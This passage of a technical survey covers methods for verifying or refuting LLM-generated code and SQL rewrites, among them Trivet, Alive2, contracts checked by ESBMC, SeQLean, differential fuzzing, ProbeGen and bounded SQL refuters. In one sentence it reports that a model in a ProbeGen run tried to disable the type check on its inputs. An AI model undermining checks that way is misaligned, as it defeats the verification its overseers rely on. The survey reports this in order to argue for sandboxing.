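The comparison favours Trivet, because Alive2 could not settle half of the fixed-width cases within its usual ten seconds. On the 15 easy valid cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet's median was 463 seconds. On the 15 hard valid cases, Alive2 proved five within two hours, while Trivet proved all 15 within 21 minutes. A sensible arrangement would run Alive2 first and use Trivet when Alive2 times out.

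The unresolved case replaces a loop, which adds x to a total n times, with `x * n`. The two agree on all ordinary numbers. But if n is 0 and x is "poison", LLVM's marker for an erroneous result, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this counterexample in its five attempts. Trivet left the case undecided and did not accept the invalid change.

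The same model settled 26 fewer cases without the prepared outline. On the loop-free proofs that it completed both with and without the outline, the outline reduced the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47. Trivet doesn't yet support memory operations or floating-point numbers. The only loop optimisations it handles are those that replace one simple loop with loop-free code.

### Contracts that a model can guess

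When code calls many functions, analysing each of them in full at every call takes too long. Charalambous and colleagues have a model write a contract for the old version of a changed function, and use the contract in its place. For their `shrink` example, in which the caller reads only the width, the contract is:

```
requires  b and o are valid pointers
assigns   o->w, o->h
ensures   o->w == b->w - 2
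```

The `assigns` line lists everything the function may change. The contract says nothing about the new height, because the caller never reads it.

ESBMC, a verifier for C, first confirms that the old function always obeys the contract. It then runs the new function as written and confirms that its width matches every width the contract allows. The old function's actual result is one of those widths, so the new result must match it. This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the contract.

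Suppose the model guesses `o->w == b->w - 3`. For a width of 10, this guess requires a result of 7, but the old function returns 8, so the guess fails the check against the old code. The system sends the counterexample to the model, which can try again. If the model guesses `o->w < b->w`, the contract is true (leaving overflow aside) but too loose. It allows a result of 7 for a width of 10, while the new function returns 8, so the comparison reports a difference that doesn't exist.

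Charalambous and colleagues tested the method on 272 pairs of C programs from a benchmark called EqBench. They first compared each pair without contracts, and then tried contracts on the pairs left undecided:

| Method | Decided | Correct | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| With contracts from Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| With contracts from Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
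| With contracts from Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

With Opus, the contracts settled 35 more pairs, but only nine of these were real differences, and the other 26 were false rejections. The contracts added no correct proofs of equivalence, so on this benchmark they gave a developer no further rewrites to accept. Some of the false rejections are actually correct, because the researchers found nine pairs that EqBench wrongly labels equivalent. In the single false acceptance, the two versions agree wherever the old one terminates, which is all the method guarantees.

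The models were better at writing contracts than these results imply. In another benchmark, each model wrote contracts that passed both checks for 36 to 40 of 51 small C programs. When asked for stricter contracts, the models rarely produced them.

### Database queries in Lean

*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) uses Lean to catch mistakes when a model translates an English question into SQL, the language of database queries. The system gets two translations and tries to prove that they return the same rows from every possible database. If they can return different rows, at least one is wrong.

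SeQLean first tries a fixed set of proof methods and a random search for a counterexample. If both fail, a model judges whether the queries are equivalent. It must then supply either a Lean proof or a small database on which the queries differ, and the system ignores its judgement unless Lean accepts the evidence. The results on two existing collections of query pairs were:

| | Calcite | Literature |
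|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 397 | 64 |
| Labelled equivalent | 393 | 35 |
| Proved without the model | 110 | 26 |
| Proved by the model | 2 | 1 |
| Refuted without the model | 0 | 8 |
| Refuted by the model | 0 | 7 |
| Undecided | 285 | 22 |

The model contributed only ten of the 154 decisions. A stronger model might decide some of the remaining pairs, but 136 of the undecided Calcite pairs use SQL features that SeQLean can't translate into Lean, so there was no theorem for a model to prove.

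Lean can prove facts about databases of any size, which a bounded check can't. For instance, one query keeps only the groups in which the average of x² is at least the square of the average of x. This condition removes nothing, because the difference between the two is the variance, which is never negative. Lean's mathematical library already contains the facts needed to prove this for groups of any size. A bounded check can also give the wrong answer. If it limits each table to two rows, a query for groups of three or more rows always returns nothing, so the check would find it equivalent to a query whose result is always empty.

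Assumptions about the data appear in the theorem. The sum of `total` equals the sum of `qty * price` only if each row's total is correct, so the theorem has to include that condition. Without it, SeQLean returns a database with one incorrect row as a counterexample.

Lean also accepted 15 counterexamples for Calcite that Gadgil and colleagues discarded. None involved the four pairs labelled non-equivalent. In each case, the Lean versions of the two queries did return different rows, but those versions, or the databases, did not match the original problem. The search ignored the pairs' rules about their data, such as a rule that every order must belong to a known customer. Without that rule, the search can generate an order with no known customer, so a query that drops such orders appears to differ from one that keeps all orders.

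SeQLean can also judge two queries equivalent when they return different results, because it treats a query's result as a set, so repeated rows count once. It treats `SELECT city FROM customers` and `SELECT DISTINCT city FROM customers` as equivalent, but in a real database the first query returns a city once for each customer there. Gadgil and colleagues argue that repeated rows are rare in practice, but a developer who replaced one query with the other could get a wrong count.

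### What each tool takes on trust

All five tools keep the model out of the trusted base. They still rely on a definition of the language, and on software that connects the definition to the code:

| Tool | Definition of the language | Other software that must be right | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| sail-x86 | 28,000 lines in Sail, a language for describing processors | Symbolic execution, solver, analysis of which registers matter later | Floating-point arithmetic, several processors at once |
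| Alive2 | LLVM operations written as solver formulas | Program that builds the formulas, solver | Loop passes beyond the bound, changes that span functions |
| Trivet | LLVM operations defined in Lean | Translation into Lean, theorem generator, Lean's core | Memory, floating-point arithmetic, most loops |
| Contract method | ESBMC's model of C | ESBMC, solver, program that sets up the comparison | Inputs on which either version never terminates |
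| SeQLean | SQL operations defined in Lean | Translation from SQL, Lean's core | Repeated rows, row order |

Lean's core is much smaller than an SMT solver, so it has less room for bugs. But the wrong results these researchers report came from other parts of the trusted base, such as SeQLean's discarded counterexamples. Ueyama and Shinagawa found that a bug in the symbolic execution tool made two equivalent pieces of code look different.

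Their definition of x86-64 also contained mistakes, including one copied from Intel's manual. The instruction `SHL EAX, CL` shifts the lower half of the 64-bit register RAX left and clears the upper half. The manual implied that a shift by zero leaves the whole register unchanged, but real processors still clear the upper half. A checker that followed the manual would accept a rewrite that skips the shift when the count is zero, although the two versions can leave different values in RAX. The researchers found the error by running about 140,000 tests on a real processor, and Intel corrected the manual in June 2026. Other mistakes appeared only when they used the definition to run whole operating systems.

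Some languages have no single correct definition. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible meanings for LLVM's `select` instruction when one of its inputs is poison, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. An optimisation could be valid under one meaning and invalid under another, so the researchers had to agree on a meaning with LLVM's developers before a proof could settle whether it was correct.

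### Why ordinary repositories are harder

Most of the frameworks and libraries in an ordinary repository have no formal definition, which is one reason Ugare and Chandra do not use formal proof. Writing these definitions is getting faster, though. Most of the work on sail-x86 took about four weeks, with Claude translating Intel's manual. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. A definition must also be tested against something reliable, which is easier for a processor than for a web framework whose behaviour changes with each release.

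Library functions cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A contract can replace a function, but the verifier needs the function's source code to check the contract. Charalambous and colleagues follow calls only to a chosen depth. Functions at that depth get a contract that allows any result and any change to memory they can reach, and the tool doesn't analyse deeper functions. This keeps the check sound, but the comparison will often fail if the function's result matters to the caller.

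Side effects are hard to reason about even when all the source code is available. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that two pointers may refer to the same object, so without further information a verifier has to consider that each memory operation might read or change any object that exists at that point. The number of cases grows quickly, and a solver can run out of time on code that looks simple.

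Tools can also miss side effects. The one Charalambous and colleagues use to compare two versions detects only changes made through a function's pointer parameters. If a rewrite returns the right value but no longer updates a global variable, such as a counter of failed logins, the tool could accept it. The tool also misses calls made through macros or function pointers, which are common in large C projects.

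## Counterexamples that show a claim of equivalence is false

Proving that two programs are equivalent requires a formal definition of the language, but disproving it often requires only a way to run the code. If two deterministic programs return different results for even one admissible input, they are not equivalent, and anyone can confirm this by running both. The input can come from any source, such as a random generator, a solver or a language model.

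A search that finds no difference proves equivalence only if it covers every input that could matter. The `foo` and `bar` snippets that the Datalog check wrongly rejected take no input, so running each once would have settled the claim. Most programs accept too many inputs to test them all.

### Thousands of generated inputs

Differential fuzzing runs two versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used it to check programs rewritten by six models. They took 364 Python programs from three collections of programming problems (HumanEval, MBPP and APPS) and asked each model for a faster version and a simpler version of each program. The prompts included an instruction to return the program unchanged if the model could not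 rewrite it safely.

A fuzzer can easily produce inputs that a program was never meant to handle. Dristi and Dwyer therefore reused input rules from an earlier project, in which GPT-4 had inferred the rules for each program and people had checked them. The fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each of the longer APPS programs. A single mismatch was enough to count a refactoring as non-equivalent.

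| Model | Refactorings not equivalent |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

These percentages cover 3,538 of the 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer removed the rest because they timed out or didn't compile. This probably hides some failures, since a rewrite that doesn't compile or never stops is not equivalent to a working program. All six models are about a year old or older, so the table is a poor guide to how often current models fail.

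The tests supplied with the three collections missed 202 of the 933 non-equivalent refactorings, or 21.65%. Having more tests per problem did not lower the miss rate. APPS has about 21 tests per problem, and they missed 22.4%, while MBPP has three per problem, and they missed 21.6%. The fuzzer found no difference in another 2,605 refactorings. Together with the 202 missed, at most 2,807 refactorings can have passed all their tests, so at least 7% of those that passed were not equivalent to the original.

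Fuzzing can miss rare differences too. If two versions differ only when a 32-bit input is 1,234,567, then 2,000 uniformly random inputs have about a one in two million chance of including it. Someone reading the code would see the number immediately.

### Inputs chosen by a model that reads the code

*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) presents ProbeGen, a method that gives a language model both programs and asks for inputs on which they might differ. ProbeGen runs the programs on those inputs and returns the results to the model, which can then try others. The model doesn't have to predict the correct output, as it would when writing a test, so misunderstanding the code only wastes an attempt.

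They collected about 10,000 solutions to problems from LBPP, a Python benchmark, and compared each with the benchmark's reference solution. To get a wide variety of mistakes, they told the models writing the solutions to act as, for example, a "careless" or "tired" developer. ProbeGen then used Gemini Flash 2.0, with at most 21 calls per solution. The table covers the 89% of solutions that ProbeGen could run:

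| | No important difference found | Important difference found |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's tests | 33.6% | 10.8% |
| Failed the benchmark's tests | 5.9% | 49.7% |

ProbeGen thus refuted 24.3% of the solutions that had passed the tests. Allamanis and Yin examined a sample of the counterexamples by hand and judged 77.1% valid, which reduces the estimated share to 18.7%. A failed search is weak evidence of equivalence, because about 15% of the solutions in which ProbeGen found nothing important had already failed a test (first column).

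The invalid counterexamples produced different outputs, but the differences didn't matter for the task. Some used inputs that the task excludes, such as a negative number of students. Others returned the same items in a different order when the task didn't specify one. ProbeGen uses another model call to filter out such cases, and without this filter it would have refuted 43% of the solutions that passed. Allamanis and Yin also tried Hypothesis, which generates random inputs, guided only by the programs' type annotations. It refuted 72% of the passing solutions that it could run, many of them on inputs outside the intended range. Dristi and Dwyer used hand-checked input rules to avoid such inputs.

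Whether a counterexample matters sometimes depends on how people will use the program. One task was to count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. ProbeGen found that two solutions give different results for the Greek text "ΣΣ". One converts the whole text to lower case and gets "σς", because Greek has a special form of the letter for the end of a word. The other converts each letter separately and gets "σσ". The difference hardly matters in a student exercise, but it could be a serious bug in software with Greek users.

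A refactoring usually has no task description specifying which inputs count, so the developer has to choose the set I in the definition of equivalence. If a model chooses I instead, it can discard a real counterexample or report an irrelevant one, but it can't turn an input on which both programs give the same output into a counterexample.

Finding a counterexample also depends on the code that compares the outputs. ProbeGen treats all exceptions as equal, so it would miss a rewrite that raises the wrong kind of error. It can also miss side effects unless someone writes code to record them. In one run, the model tried to disable the check on the types of its inputs. The attempt failed, but it shows why such a search should run in a sandbox.

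### Asking a solver for a small table

Models also rewrite database queries to make them faster. In *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, Narasayya and Chaudhuri had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 rewrite Microsoft SQL Server queries from four customers' databases and three public benchmarks. They discarded the roughly 32% of rewrites that returned different results from the original query, which left more than 3,100.

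*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) misreports this result as roughly a third of over 3,100 rewrites of production queries. The 3,100 are the rewrites whose results matched, so the total must have been around 4,600. About two thirds of the 3,100 were rewrites of benchmark queries, not production queries.

The true share of wrong rewrites may be higher than 32%, because each comparison used only the data already in the database. Two queries can agree on today's data and differ after someone adds a row. A bounded refuter searches for such data by limiting each table to a few rows, treating the values in them as unknowns, and asking an SMT solver for values that make the results differ. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, give this example:

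```
Q1:  SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4
     UNION ALL
     SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE price < 500

Q2:  SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4
```

`UNION ALL` joins two results and keeps any duplicates. Suppose the table has at most one row, with an unknown star rating s and price p. Write [condition] for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. If the row exists, then

```
copies returned by Q1  =  [s < 4] + [p < 500]
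copies returned by Q2  =  [s < 4]
```

The solver looks for values that make these two numbers different, and any price below 500 works. For example, a five-star hotel that costs 400 appears once in the result of Q1 but not in the result of Q2.

Ding and colleagues' tool, SQLUTION, uses formulas much like these. It needs 26 variables and operators for this example, while an older kind of refuter, which describes the input and output tables row by row, needs 179. Ding and colleagues tested SQLUTION on 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider, a benchmark for translating English questions into SQL. SQLUTION handled all of them, including 271 non-equivalent pairs. Polygon, an earlier refuter, supported 716 pairs, of which 162 were non-equivalent.

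Ding and colleagues call such a tool complete, because it never rejects a true claim if its formulas are right. But it is not sound if a developer accepts a claim whenever the tool finds no counterexample, since the smallest counterexample may have more rows than the limit allows. According to *Few Rows Tell Them Apart*, a fifth of the pairs that another bounded refuter, VeriEQL, reported as "checked" in one test suite were not equivalent. Two of these pairs needed counterexamples with over a thousand rows.

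### When a failed search becomes a proof

For some queries, it is possible to calculate a completeness threshold, which is a number of rows B such that if two queries are not equivalent, they differ on some database with at most B rows in each table. If a search up to B rows per table finds no difference, the queries are equivalent.

*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves such thresholds for queries that remove duplicates in some places but not in others. Its simplest example has two queries for the names of VIP customers:

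```
QA:  SELECT DISTINCT c.name
     FROM Customer AS c
     WHERE c.type = 'vip'

QB:  SELECT d.name
     FROM (SELECT DISTINCT c.cid, c.name
           FROM Customer AS c
           WHERE c.type = 'vip') AS d
```

QA returns each name once. QB returns a name once for each customer who has it, since `cid` is the customer's number. With one customer in the table, both queries return that customer's name once, or nothing if the customer is not a VIP. They differ on this table:

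| cid | name | type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | vip |
| 2 | Ana | vip |

QA returns "Ana" once and QB returns it twice. A search limited to one row would therefore miss the difference.

The threshold for each table is 2^w × t rows, where t is the number of times a query uses the table and w is the largest number of columns in one use whose different values add copies to the answer. Both t and w take the larger of the two queries' values. Both queries use `Customer` once, so t is 1. In QB, different values of `cid` add copies of a name, so w is 1 and the threshold is two rows.

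If QB started with `SELECT DISTINCT d.name`, no column would add copies, so w would be 0 and the threshold would be one row. The two queries would agree on every table with at most one row, which would prove that they are equivalent. The same one-row search would have given the wrong answer for the original pair.

Two values per column are enough. If n VIP customers share a name, QB returns n copies and QA returns one, so the difference is n − 1, which is zero when n is 1 but not when n is 2. When several columns add copies, each has its own number of values, and the difference is a polynomial in those numbers. The paper proves that for any two non-equivalent queries of this kind, one can build a database in which the polynomial is non-zero for some choice of ones and twos.

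The basic result covers queries that join tables and filter rows by certain equality conditions, with any mixture of `DISTINCT` and ordinary selection. The stored tables must not contain duplicate rows. Under further conditions, the paper extends the result to tables with declared keys and to comparisons such as `price < 500`. It leaves totals, averages and some range conditions on columns that the query doesn't return for future work. The result also doesn't cover the hotel query, which uses `UNION ALL`, although a refuter needs no threshold once it has found a counterexample.

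The threshold can be too large to be practical. When w = 6, it is 64 rows for each use of a table. But merging the columns that neither query examines reduces w from 6 to 3 in one of the paper's examples. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often a solver could finish the search. Many of the customers' queries in Narasayya and Chaudhuri's study use grouping or outer joins, which the theorem doesn't cover.

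### Running both queries on the real database

A solver relies on a formal description of SQL, but database systems disagree about what some queries mean. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, compare two ways to calculate an average age, `AVG(age)` and `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)`. For two employees aged 20 and 21, the results are:

| System | `AVG(age)` | `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` |
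|---|---|---|
| SQLite, PostgreSQL | 20.5 | 20 |
| MySQL | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| SQL Server | 20 | 20 |

Replacing one expression with the other is therefore wrong on SQLite and PostgreSQL, but does not change this result on the other two systems. VeriEQL, which uses one fixed description of SQL, classifies the two queries as equivalent.

An and Rigger's tool, SQLWitness, avoids this problem by generating small tables and running both queries on the actual database system. For each data type, it starts with two ordinary values and NULL, which marks a missing value. It then adds constants from the queries and, for numbers, their neighbours, so `age >= 20` adds 19, 20 and 21. The tables can grow from round to round. SQLWitness stops after 19 consecutive rounds in which none of the conditions it monitors has a new outcome. This stopping rule is a rule of thumb, so failing to find a counterexample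 does not prove that the queries are equivalent.

Formal descriptions are particularly weak at handling text. VeriEQL treated the conditions `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` as equivalent, although a row where only `name2 = 'b'` is true meets the second condition but not the first. The difference between `SUBSTR(date, 1, 4) = '2013'` and `date BETWEEN '201301' AND '201312'` is less obvious. Both seem to select dates in 2013, but the text `'2013'` meets only the first because it comes before `'201301'` in alphabetical order.

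An and Rigger compared SQLWitness with VeriEQL and with ParSEval, which uses a solver to generate tables and then runs the queries on them. On Spider and a similar benchmark called BIRD, the three tools together refuted 1,111 pairs. The table shows how many of these each tool refuted, for some of the differences involved:

| Difference | Pairs | SQLWitness | ParSEval | VeriEQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
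| How tables are joined | 266 | 95.9% | 79.7% | 58.6% |
| Missing values | 180 | 96.7% | 60.6% | 48.9% |
| Text | 51 | 88.2% | 76.5% | 13.7% |
| Conversion between types | 17 | 82.4% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
| Result not fully determined by the query | 16 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 75.0% |

The percentages leave out non-equivalent pairs that all three tools missed. SQLWitness refuted 923 of the 1,111 pairs in all ten runs, but it never refuted another 50. Of these 50, 18 needed a value that SQLWitness doesn't generate. For example, sorting by `longitude` and by `ABS(longitude)` gives different results only if some longitudes are negative, and SQLWitness generated no negative ones. Another 21 needed a particular combination of values, and the remaining 11 depended on the order in which rows were inserted. A solver-based tool had found a counterexample for each of the 50, so both kinds of tool are useful.

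Some of the solvers' counterexamples failed on the real database, where both queries returned the same result. Depending on the tool and benchmark, this happened for between 0.6% and 24.4% of pairs. The main cause was queries that sort their results and keep only the first row, because the database can return any of the rows tied for first. Running each counterexample on the real system exposes these cases.

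A tie can also make a correct rewrite look wrong. If the two queries return different tied rows, SQLWitness reports a counterexample, because An and Rigger count any difference in results as one. But the original query doesn't specify which of the tied rows to return, so the rewrite may still be a valid refinement.

### Telling real differences from false rejections

A conservative checker gives the same answer to a wrong rewrite and to a correct one it can't prove equivalent. Narasayya and Chaudhuri built such a checker, QO-Verify, from the rules that SQL Server uses to find faster forms of a query. It applies the rules to both queries and returns "True" if the queries have a form in common, and "Unknown" otherwise.

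QO-Verify proved about 37% of the 3,100 rewrites equivalent to the original. It succeeded for 95% of the rewrites produced by asking the model for hints about how to run the query, many of which don't change its meaning, but for only 8% of those produced when the model could rewrite the query freely. The rewrites marked "Unknown" had all returned the right results on the existing data, but some may still be wrong. Narasayya and Chaudhuri suggest searching for counterexamples to eliminate them.

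In the earlier example of 100 equivalence claims, the checker rejected 55 and left them for a reviewer, though only 10 were false. If a refuter finds counterexamples to eight of those 10, the reviewer can reject those eight immediately and send the counterexamples back to the model. The other 47 still need review because two of them are false, but the share of false claims among those left to review falls from 18% to about 4%.

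The refuter can also run first. An and Rigger suggest running SQLWitness, which took an average of 0.12 seconds per pair, before a slower solver. It takes longer when a query joins many tables, and one of the customers' queries in the Microsoft study used 28 tables. SeQLean and Trivet search for both a proof and a counterexample, and have Lean check whichever they find.

Counterexamples would make it easy to show that some of the claims the Datalog check rejected are false. For example, a message that is present but empty refutes the claim about `has_value` and `IsEmpty`. The true claim about the `switch` statement has no counterexample, so it would stay undecided.

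Other differences don't show up in an ordinary run. A test would have to simulate a `malloc` failure to expose the problem that Sistla and colleagues describe in the cache rewrite. The loop that reads past the end of an array may still return the right answer, so detecting the error would take a sanitizer. Testing also requires both programs to run, and a code fragment can't run until someone supplies the missing types and functions.
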